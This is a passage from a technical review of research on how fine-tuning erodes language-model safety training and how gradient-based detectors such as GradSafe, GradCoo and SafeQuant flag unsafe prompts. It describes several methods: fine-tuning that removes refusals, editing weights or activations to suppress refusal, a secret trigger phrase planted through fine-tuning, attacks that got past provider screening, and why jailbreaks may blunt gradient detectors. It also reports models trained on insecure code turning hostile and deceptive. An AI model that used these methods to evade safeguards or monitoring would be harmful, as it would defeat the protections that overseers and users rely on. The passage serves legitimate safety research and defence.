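Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something similar in real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmless examples from Alpaca, then measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%, compared with 7.3% and 74.3% for Qwen2.5.

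| Model and method | Attack success rate after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Extra safety tuning beforehand didn't prevent this. After training on 256 additional refusals, Llama 3.1 began with an attack success rate of 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised it to 85.7%, higher than without the extra refusals. With 10,000 additional refusals, it reached 59.6%. Choosing harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful ones lowered the attack success rate in most cases, but never below 50%.

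Fine-tuning with LoRA protects safety training from small amounts of harmless data, but the results from Zhang and colleagues show that it doesn't protect against harmful data. It is therefore useful as a precaution only for customers who aren't trying to remove the safety training.

Guo and colleagues explain the damage as a routing failure. They argue that a model learns to recognise harmful material before safety tuning, and that safety tuning mainly connects that recognition to refusing instead of answering. Later fine-tuning disturbs this connection but leaves the recognition in place.

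Their first piece of evidence comes from gradients. For each of 100 harmful requests they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, and combined the gradients into a matrix known as the empirical Fisher:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Adding a small vector v to the weights changes the log-probability of refusal i by about gᵢ · v. The quantity vᵀFv is the average square of these changes, so it measures how sensitive refusals are to movement in the direction of v. The largest eigenvalue of F, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, is the sensitivity in the direction where it is greatest.

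Before the extra safety tuning, the top direction in the weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on relatively few directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers.

These measurements fit the routing account but don't establish it. Refusals are stock replies and science answers aren't, so the gradients of refusals would probably be more alike than those of science answers even if the account were wrong. Sharpness also rises automatically when a refusal becomes less likely, because an improbable reply has a larger gradient. The rise may therefore be partly a result of the failure rather than a cause.

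Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence by translating the activations at each layer into the words they made more likely. In the damaged model, support for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, much as it had before the damage, but support for complying started earlier and grew larger. The same thing happened in the toy model.

They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying those at the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in the model's preference for refusing. Hardly any computation remains after that layer, so copying its output almost guarantees the safe model's first word, and the high figure isn't decisive.

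The recovery results are better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples had damaged the model's safety, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. In the version of Llama 3.1 with 256 extra refusals, starting each reply with an apology cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training.

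Guo and colleagues used ten examples, far fewer than Zhang and colleagues needed for their partial repairs. But someone had trained the models Zhang and colleagues repaired to give harmful answers, whereas the models in Guo and colleagues' study had only drifted. Deliberate damage may be harder to repair, although the two studies also used different repair data and tests.

### Weakening refusal without training

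Anyone with a model's weights can also weaken its refusals without training it, by altering its activations while it runs or by editing the weights directly. This is easy because safety behaviour depends on a small part of the model. Guo and colleagues cite 2024 research by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and other studies that trace safety behaviour to a small number of neurons and layers.

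When a model is fine-tuned, the provider can inspect the data file and the series of weight updates. Editing the weights directly involves no training data, so defences that screen training data can't detect it. Customers of a fine-tuning API can't make such edits, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can, so safety tuning for these models would be insufficient even if it could survive every fine-tuning attack.

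### Emergent misalignment

The attacks described so far make a model comply with harmful requests. Training on a narrow fault can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

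*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that training on insecure code with an educational purpose doesn't have this effect, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such answers. An assistant that quietly puts flaws into a user's program is probably malicious in other ways, unlike one that writes flawed code for a security class.

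*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) tests for the same effect in a model that reads images. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They asked it 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures and 150 questions without pictures. A judge model scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of the three scores.

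The average score on picture questions rose from 1.4 to 70.7, and the score on text questions reached 41.2. The gap was wider with the smallest LoRA adapter, which scored 39.1 on picture questions and 1.2 on text questions. A developer who tested that model only on text would have found almost nothing wrong. Gulati and Raval suggest that text-only tests underestimate the damage in models that also read images. The gap may instead have arisen because the picture questions looked more like the training data, in which case a model trained on text might show the opposite gap. Either way, it makes sense to test a model in the format of its fine-tuning data.

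Gulati and Raval also report that training on a mix of 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples was enough to raise the score on picture questions to 39.12 ± 1.51. They give the same score and margin for the smallest adapter trained on entirely harmful data. Both figures are unlikely to match by chance, so one of the results may be a copying error.

Repa​ir was again only partial. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject reduced the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Adjusting the model's activations while it ran reduced the score to 50.4 at best, and adjusting them in the opposite direction made the model worse. The study covers one small model answering questions, so despite its title, it doesn't show what a misaligned agent would do when it can take actions.

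### Whether a damaged model is dangerous

Most of these results depend on an automatic judge that labels answers as harmful or safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that such labels mean little unless researchers also check that the model still works.

One study fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless tasks, most of which had answers that could be marked right or wrong, and then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions sometimes replied with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that it marked unsafe rose from 7% to 36% after this training. That increase overstates the loss of safety, because answering a request for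 bomb-making instructions with the letter C gives the user no harmful information.

When the task called for longer answers, the results were mixed and mostly mild. The share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on school mathematics but fell to 3.6% after training on science reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the least safe model at the start, it fell from 27% to 8.5% after the mathematics training and to 14.2% after the science training. The direction of the change could also depend on the test. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

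This seems to conflict with the collapse that Guo and colleagues found. The difference is partly because Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only LoRA, which also did little damage in Guo and colleagues' study when there was little data. The training data may matter too, since Alpaca, unlike school mathematics, trains a model to do whatever the user asks. The studies also used different harmful prompts and different judges.

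The capability objection weakens one of Guo and colleagues' results. After all its weights were fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its harmful answers may therefore have been of little use, despite an attack success rate of 71.2%. Even after 100 examples, its score had fallen by nearly 14 points, more than expected if fine-tuning had affected only refusal. Qwen2.5 lost less than 5 points with the same number of examples, so it's better evidence that refusal can fail while most knowledge remains.

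The objection is weak against the ORPO attacks, which raised the average share of unsafe answers from 29% to 75% and left general ability almost unchanged. The evidence for deliberate misalignment is therefore stronger than the evidence for accidental damage.

Capability scores can also mislead. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 lost points after LoRA training mainly because it didn't follow instructions on answer format, which happened on more than a fifth of the questions in a reading test. A model that scores low for this reason could still be harmful. Nor does a high score in school mathematics show that a model's advice on explosives would work. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of how coherent the answers are, and rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. It would be more convincing to have experts check whether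 the harmful answers are correct, but that is slow and expensive.

### What fine-tuning services screen for

A provider can check a customer's data before training and the finished model afterwards. Microsoft does both in its Azure service, according to documentation from March 2025. An automatic check rejects training data that contains harmful content above a set severity, and it reports the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

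OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, sensitive data and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. It appears to screen training files as well. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on its developer forum, customers complain that OpenAI rejected their files as unsafe even though its public moderation tool had passed almost everything in them. If they're right, the screening has become much stricter since 2023.

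These checks look for harmful content in the data and harmful answers to standard questions, and an attacker can avoid both. Qi and colleagues had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when they included a secret phrase. Without the phrase, 4.2% of its answers to test questions got the worst grade, close to the original model's 1.8%, but with the phrase 63.3% did.

Egler and colleagues assembled eight attacks, including some that spread the harm over examples that each look harmless. They ran the attacks through OpenAI's API on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and all eight got past its checks. They then built an automated auditor from Claude Sonnet 4 that could read the training data, query the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and adapt its tests to anything suspicious it found. It detected 56.2% of the attacks with a 1% false positive rate. An auditor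 that could only run a standard set of harmful questions detected 19.4% at the same false positive rate.

The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because Egler and colleagues measured false positives on 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. When they raised the threshold enough to eliminate that alarm, the same auditor caught 6.2% of the attacks. Detection is also difficult because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so flagging a model for weakened refusals is not entirely wrong.

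## How GradSafe reads a prompt's gradient

GradSafe, a detector that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks a prompt using the gradient that would come from training a model to comply with it. Fine-tuning services instead check the text of a customer's examples or of the finished model's answers. GradSafe requires the weights of a safety-tuned model and four example prompts, but no training of its own. The original experiments used Llama-2 7B Chat, the open-weight model that lost much of its safety tuning in five training steps in the 2023 fine-tuning attacks.

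### From a prompt to a score

GradSafe puts each prompt into a fixed template that tells the model to act as a helpful assistant and help with the query, and attaches the reply "Sure". It then computes the loss on that reply and uses one backward pass to get the gradient. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so a provider could run the check before the user gets any output.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies. When they made the version of Llama-2 7B without safety tuning start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The gradient on even a one-word reply should therefore contain much of what safety tuning taught the model.

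*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation in which the loss covers both the word "Sure" and the marker between the prompt and the reply. Part of the gradient may therefore reflect how predictable the end of the prompt was, which has little to do with harm.

The gradient has billions of entries, and GradSafe compares them in small slices. It cuts the gradient of each weight matrix into its rows and, separately, into its columns. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices each, which gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, or 2,498,560 slices in total. Each entry in these matrices appears in two slices, one row and one column.

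For each slice it uses, GradSafe stores a reference gradient from known harmful prompts and compares the same slice of the new prompt's gradient with that reference by cosine similarity. Suppose a slice had only two entries and its reference was (3, 4). All the vectors in this table have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25.

| New prompt's slice | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
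|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 |

The prompt's score is the plain average over the n slices in use:

score = (1/n) Σ cos(gᵢ, rᵢ)

where gᵢ is slice i of the prompt's gradient and rᵢ is the reference for that slice. GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. A prompt with cosines of 0.96, 0 and −1 in three slices would score −0.01 and pass, while one with 0.96, 0.5 and −0.4 would score 0.35 and raise an alarm.

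Each slice counts equally in this average, even if the gradient there is tiny. The average also keeps the sign of each cosine, so a slice that points exactly opposite to the reference lowers the score as much as a perfect match raises it. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a flaw and proposes a detector that ignores the sign.

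### Choosing the slices

GradSafe uses only the gradient slices that separate two harmful reference prompts from two harmless ones. One harmful prompt simply asks for fake news about China. The other is a jailbreak template that demands an "unhinged" second answer and ends by asking for a pornographic story. The harmless prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. GradSafe pairs all four prompts with the reply "Sure".

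Averaging the two harmful gradients gives the reference gradient. GradSafe then computes how closely each of the four prompts matches this reference in every slice, and subtracts the average cosine of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. It keeps a slice if this gap is greater than 1. Xie and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three slices:

| Prompt | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
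|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmful B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harmless C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Harmless D | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap | −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

GradSafe keeps only slice 3. In Llama-2 7B, it keeps 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns, or about 200,000 slices, 8% of the total. Xie and colleagues call the weights in these slices "safety-critical parameters". If the slices are of average length, the stored reference still contains about a billion numbers, compared with 6.5 billion for the full gradient of the same matrices.

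The threshold strongly affects how many rows and columns are kept. A minimum gap of 0.5 would keep 56% of the rows and 73% of the columns, while a minimum of 1.5 would keep about 1% of the rows and 0.2% of the columns.

No cosine can be greater than 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless prompts have a negative average cosine. Training the model to answer "Sure" to the cake and pet requests must therefore push these weights in roughly the opposite direction from training it to answer "Sure" to the harmful ones. It's a little surprising that so many slices meet such a demanding condition.

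The condition on the harmful prompts is much weaker, because the reference is their own average and they resemble it partly by construction. Even two gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, which have zero cosine similarity, each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. If the harmless prompts averaged −0.3 in that slice, the gap would be 1.01 and GradSafe would keep the slice.

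Four prompts are also too few to show what a slice responds to. A slice that separates fake news and pornography from cakes and pets could equally be responding to harm or to those particular subjects. That these weights are "safety-critical" is therefore a hypothesis that only tests on other prompts can support.

### Why refusal affects the gradient

Xie and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts paired with "Sure" have similar gradients because training on any of them would work against the model's safety tuning. A short calculation supports this, at least for the last step of the model's computation.

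Before it writes a token, the model gives every token k in its vocabulary a number zₖ and turns these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

For the reply "Sure", the loss is then:

L = −ln p(Sure) = −z(Sure) + ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

Differentiating the second form with respect to each zₖ gives the gradient at the output, which is the list of predicted probabilities pₖ with 1 subtracted from the entry for "Sure".

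Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B Chat starts its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful prompts in their test, so the main alternative to "Sure" as the first word is usually "I". The next table uses invented probabilities and treats all the remaining tokens as a single token, "other".

| Model's reaction | Probabilities of "Sure", "I", other | Gradient at the output | Length | Cosine with the first row |
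|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.02, 0.90, 0.08 | (−0.98, 0.90, 0.08) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | (−0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Mostly complies | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | (−0.20, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Complies | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | (−0.10, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.13 | 0.71 |

If the model was going to refuse, learning to answer "Sure" mostly means taking probability away from "I", the first word of the refusal. This is true whether the prompt was about fake news or bombs, so refused prompts have nearly identical output gradients. If the model was going to comply, there is little to learn, and most of the probability that shifts to "Sure" comes from various other words.

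The same pattern carries over to the gradients of the weights. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the signal flowing back from the output is a sum of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, each multiplied by that token's entry in the output gradient. For a refused prompt, this sum is close to the vector for "I" minus the vector for "Sure". Shortcut connections between layers carry it back through the whole model, though each layer also adds its own signals.

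This helps to explain how a harmless prompt can have a negative cosine in some slices even though the cosine between the two kinds of output gradient is 0.71. If the vector for "Sure" has a 1 at some position and the vector for "I" has a 2, then, ignoring the other tokens, the error signal there is −0.98 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 = 0.82 for the refused prompt and −0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = −0.06 for the harmless one. Katz and colleagues show that the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum, over the tokens of the text, of products of incoming activations and error signals. A row of that gradient therefore contains the incoming activations multiplied by the error signal at one position. If the two prompts have similar activations, their rows for this position point in nearly opposite directions, and GradSafe's filter would select that row.

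The cosine of a row also depends on how similar the activations are, so GradSafe's score reflects at least two things: how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and what its activations represent about the prompt's subject and wording.

The calculation suggests that a jailbreak can weaken the signal GradSafe uses to detect it, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. A jailbreak works by making the model less likely to refuse, and the likelihood of refusal is part of what GradSafe measures. If a jailbreak moved the probabilities all the way from the first row of the table to the last, its output gradient would be the same as that of a harmless prompt, and only the activations could still distinguish the two.

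The table also suggests that this part of the signal would fade only once the chance of "Sure" is high. As that chance rises from 2% to 50%, the gradient becomes half as long but hardly changes direction, and GradSafe uses only the direction. GradSafe might therefore easily detect a jailbreak that succeeds half the time but have more trouble with one that removes nearly all resistance.

Recent work on activations partly supports the inference. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that each of three types of successful jailbreak suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal, its signal for harmfulness, or both, before the model had written anything. Jailbreaks made by repeated rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, so jailbreaks don't all weaken the same part of what GradSafe measures.

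### Results on two test sets

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat and XSTest. ToxicChat (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 prompts that people sent to a public chatbot in spring 2023. About 7% of them are toxic, so a detector that guesses at random would get an AUPRC of about 0.07, compared with 0.44 on XSTest.

XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, to catch detectors that overreact to wording. Its other 200 prompts are harmful requests written as a contrast. XSTest is therefore the more useful of the two for telling whether a detector responds to content or to alarming words.

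The next table compares GradSafe with commercial moderation services and with language models used as detectors. Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2 7B that its developers fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to label text as safe or unsafe. GPT-4 and the ordinary Llama-2 7B Chat simply got an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

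F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 | 0.238 | 0.473 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | none | none | 0.594 | 0.686 |
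| GPT-4 | none | none | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | none | none | 0.373 | 0.672 |

Three of the detectors have no AUPRC because they didn't supply the continuous scores needed to calculate one.

GradSafe beat Llama Guard on both test sets, even though Llama Guard had thousands of training examples and GradSafe had four. GPT-4 had a slightly better F1 than GradSafe on XSTest. It caught 194 of the 200 harmful prompts to GradSafe's 190, and raised about 27 false alarms to GradSafe's 32. Xie and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to the fact that it is a stronger model than Llama-2. They couldn't check whether GradSafe would do better on GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

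The comparison with Llama-2 itself is more informative, because both detectors use the same weights. On XSTest, Llama-2 labeled about 191 of the 250 harmless prompts unsafe. GradSafe flagged about 32 of the 250, but missed eight more harmful prompts than Llama-2 did. So the gradient contained information about these prompts that was missing from the model's one-word verdicts. A longer instruction or a few examples might have improved the verdicts, but Xie and colleagues didn't try either.

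These XSTest results are evidence that GradSafe does more than match alarming words. But all the harmful prompts in XSTest are short and direct, so the results can't show whether GradSafe would detect the same requests if they were disguised.

On ToxicChat, GradSafe had a fairly high miss rate, which the F1 score doesn't show. Its recall was 66.7% and its precision 75.3%, which means that in a test half of about 5,080 prompts, it caught roughly 240 toxic prompts, missed 120 and raised 80 false alarms. Llama Guard had almost the same precision but caught only 39.6% of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's tool caught 14.5%, although most of its alarms were correct, which suggests that its default threshold was too strict for this test.

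GradSafe uses a threshold of 0.25 for both test sets, but the paper gives no reason for that value. The AUPRC figures don't depend on the threshold, so they are the safer basis for comparison.

A larger problem is that Xie and colleagues use "jailbreak prompts", the term in their paper's title, for any unsafe prompt, including plain requests that Llama-2 would refuse. Jailbreak attempts make up only 1.75% of the prompts in ToxicChat and about a quarter of the toxic ones. They were written to get past a different chatbot, and the paper gives no separate score for them. The tests therefore mostly cover prompts that a safety-tuned model resists, for which the calculation above predicts the strongest signal. Sheta and colleagues later ran tests on conversations, and the results were much less favourable.

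### Changing the reply, the model and the examples

The paper also reports how GradSafe performs when one part of the method changes. The table shows results on XSTest, where guessing scores about 0.44.

| Version | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat with the reply "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Same model with "I'm sorry" | 0.914 |
| Same model with "I" | 0.687 |
| Llama-2 7B before chat and safety training, with "Sure" | 0.574 |

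Xie and colleagues expected a refusal to work about as well as "Sure", because both directly concern whether the model should comply. They chose "I" as a neutral reply that would not affect the safety-critical weights. But "I" is hardly neutral for Llama-2, because nearly all of the model's refusals begin with that word.

The output gradient may also help explain the poor result. If the model was already likely to say "I", the gradient for that reply is small, and its direction depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other tokens. Suppose the model refuses two prompts, and its probabilities for "Sure", "I" and all other tokens are (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) for one and (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) for the other. The cosine between their output gradients is above 0.99 when the reply is "Sure", but only 0.85 when it is "I". The harmful prompts' gradients are therefore less similar with "I",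 and GradSafe depends on that similarity.

This reasoning can also explain why "I'm sorry" works even though it too begins with "I". Llama-2 usually follows "I" with "cannot" or "apologize", so the rest of the reply would still be unexpected and produce a sizeable gradient. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but refusals clearly carry a usable signal, and *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) later combined a compliant reply with a refusing one.

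GradSafe's score of 0.574 on the model without safety tuning is the best evidence that the method depends on safety tuning. If the gradient mainly reflected a prompt's subject, GradSafe should have scored higher on this model, which had already been trained on a lot of text about crime and violence. But Llama-2 7B Chat was also trained to hold a conversation, and a model without that training is unlikely to treat "Sure" as the start of an answer, so the difference in scores may not be due to safety tuning alone. A fairer test would use a model that can follow instructions but was never trained to refuse.

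Safety tuning a model doesn't guarantee that GradSafe will work on it. Xie and colleagues warned that results might vary between models, and Sheta and colleagues later got near-random results with Qwen2.5 7B, even though it is safety-tuned.

The choice of harmful reference prompts matters more than a reader would guess from the headline score. Xie and colleagues wrote ten harmful and ten harmless prompts with ChatGPT's help, then drew from each pool at random, repeating the draw ten times for each sample size.

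| Number of prompts drawn | AUPRC, varying the harmful prompts | AUPRC, varying the harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.911 ± 0.042 | 0.934 ± 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.928 ± 0.022 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.934 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The ten-prompt result has none because the whole pool is ten prompts. The published pair of harmful prompts scored 0.936, better than the average pair. If the results for random pairs follow a bell curve, about three in ten would score below Llama Guard's 0.889. Increasing the number of harmful prompts easily solves most of this problem, and anyone who deployed GradSafe would presumably do so.

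The harmless prompts hardly matter because GradSafe uses them only to help choose the slices. It uses the harmful prompts for that too, but also to compute the reference gradient that it compares with the gradient of every new prompt.

Choosing slices improves detection considerably. When Xie and colleagues treated the whole gradient as one long vector and computed a single cosine, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's. On that test set, GradSafe's entire advantage over Llama Guard came from using selected slices. But the single cosine includes weights that the filter would have discarded, and it lets the largest entries dominate, whereas GradSafe gives every slice the same influence. The experiment doesn't show which difference lowered the AUPRC. Averaging the cosines of all 2.5 million slices would have separated the two effects.

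### GradSafe-Adapt

The version described so far, which the paper calls GradSafe-Zero, gives each selected slice the same weight in the score. If a provider has labelled prompts from its own users, it can learn better weights from them. GradSafe-Adapt does this with logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the toy model from earlier:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢcᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the prompt's cosine similarity with the reference in slice i. Training finds the weights wᵢ and the constant b that best fit the labels. An unreliable slice gets a weight near zero, and a slice where harmful prompts tend to have low cosines can get a negative weight. Because the language model doesn't change, this training takes far less computation than fine-tuning a model such as Llama Guard.

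Xie and colleagues trained GradSafe-Adapt on one half of ToxicChat and tested it on the other. AUPRC rose from 0.755 to 0.816. At the thresholds they used, recall rose from 66.7% to 87.2% but precision fell from 75.3% to 62.0%, so F1 improved only from 0.707 to 0.725.

With 20% of the training half, about 1,000 prompts, it also did roughly as well as a Llama Guard trained on all of it. This is useful for a provider with few labelled examples.

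Xie and colleagues also trained the logistic regression without slice selection, giving it one cosine for each whole weight matrix. It reached an AUPRC of 0.731, which is lower than GradSafe-Zero's score, even though GradSafe-Zero used only four prompts. Dividing the matrices into rows and columns therefore seems to matter more here than having thousands of labels.

GradSafe-Adapt learns a weight for each of about 200,000 cosines from only about 5,000 training prompts, so it could easily pick up accidents of the training data. Its good score on the other half of ToxicChat shows that it learned something that carries over to new prompts, but those came from the same chatbot website in the same two weeks as the training prompts and probably share much of their style. Xie and colleagues didn't test the trained version on XSTest, which might have shown whether it had learned to recognise harmful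 requests or the way that website's users tended to phrase them.

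## Other detectors that read a prompt's gradient

GradSafe uses the signs and relative sizes of the entries in selected slices of a gradient, and ignores each slice's overall magnitude. Other detectors use different information from gradients and also have good reported results, which makes it harder to say what the useful signal is. GradCoo, SafeQuant and Gradient-Controlled Decoding use gradients with respect to the model's weights, as GradSafe does. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter use gradients with respect to the prompt, which contain a different kind of information.

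### Dropping the signs

Yang, Yan and colleagues describe GradCoo in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*. They designed it to recognise gradients that have the same pattern as a harmful one but different signs. GradCoo pairs each prompt with "Sure" and computes the gradient with respect to the weights. It stores a harmless reference gradient as well as a harmful one, each averaged over two of GradSafe's four example prompts.

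GradCoo splits every gradient by model component, such as an attention head, rescales the entries in each component by their standard deviation, and makes them all positive. If p is the result for the new prompt, h for the harmful reference and b for the harmless one, the component's score is

s = (p · h) / (p · h + p · b)

A score above 0.5 means the prompt matches the harmful reference better than the harmless one. GradCoo averages the scores of all components and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

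The two-entry vectors used earlier for GradSafe show what this gains and loses. The harmful reference is again (3, 4).

| Prompt's gradient | Cosine with the reference | Gradient without signs | Cosine without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | (3, 4) | 1 |

GradSafe would treat (−3, −4) as strong evidence that a prompt is harmless, while GradCoo would match it to the reference. GradCoo would be right if the prompt were harmful. If the prompt were harmless, GradCoo would be discarding useful evidence, because training on that prompt would push the weights the opposite way from training on harmful ones. GradSafe deliberately selects slices where harmless examples do this. GradCoo also gives (4, −3) and (4, 3) the same score, although only (4, 3) resembles the reference.

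Without signs, all gradients look fairly similar. If the entries of two unrelated gradients followed a bell curve, dropping the signs would raise the cosine between them from about 0 to about 0.64. The harmless reference compensates for this. With a harmless reference of (4, 3) and no rescaling, the prompt (−3, −4) would score 25/49, or 0.51, and (4, −3) would score 0.49. The scores are close, but they still rank the prompts by which reference each matches better.

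With Llama-2 7B Chat, GradCoo reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, compared with 0.755 and 0.936 for GradSafe. On XSTest it caught 185 of the 200 harmful prompts and raised about 23 false alarms, while GradSafe caught 190 and raised 32. GradCoo was also less sensitive to the choice of examples. When Yang and colleagues redrew the examples five times for each sample size from one to six pairs, the standard deviation stayed below 0.01. Six different compliant replies gave an AUPRC between 0.940 and 0.960.

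The gains are modest, and the experiments meant to explain them are hard to interpret. If GradCoo keeps the signs, its AUPRC on XSTest falls from 0.955 to 0.575. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the signs must be removed, but the formula may be the problem. With signs, the two dot products can nearly cancel in the denominator. A prompt with dot products of 10 and −9 would score 10, while one with 10 and −11, which is less like the harmless reference, would score −10. GradSafe keeps the signs and still gets 0.936, so signs by themselves can't be that damaging.

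Leaving out the rescaling lowers performance just as much, to an AUPRC of 0.571. This is surprising, because dividing a component's entries by a constant doesn't change how that component ranks prompts, only how much it affects the average. Either a few components dominate the average without the rescaling, or the rescaling does more than the paper describes.

GradCoo also worked on XSTest with Qwen2.5 7B, beating the F1 of the model's own verdicts by 11.5 points. The gain was 14.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and not significant for versions of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Sheta and colleagues got near-random results from GradSafe on Qwen2.5 7B, but they used jailbreaks spread over whole conversations, a much harder test than XSTest's short, direct requests. The contrast therefore doesn't show that dropping the signs makes gradient detection work on Qwen.

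### Recording only where the gradient is large

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) discards the sizes of the entries as well as their signs. It also pairs each prompt with "Sure", but uses the gradient of only the model's last five layers. For each neuron, it sets the 200 entries with the largest absolute values, about 5% of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0.

If SafeQuant kept only the entry with the largest absolute value in a two-entry gradient, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) would both become (0, 1), while (4, 3) and (4, −3) would both become (1, 0). SafeQuant therefore ignores signs, as GradCoo does, but it turns (3, 4) and (4, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96, into vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.

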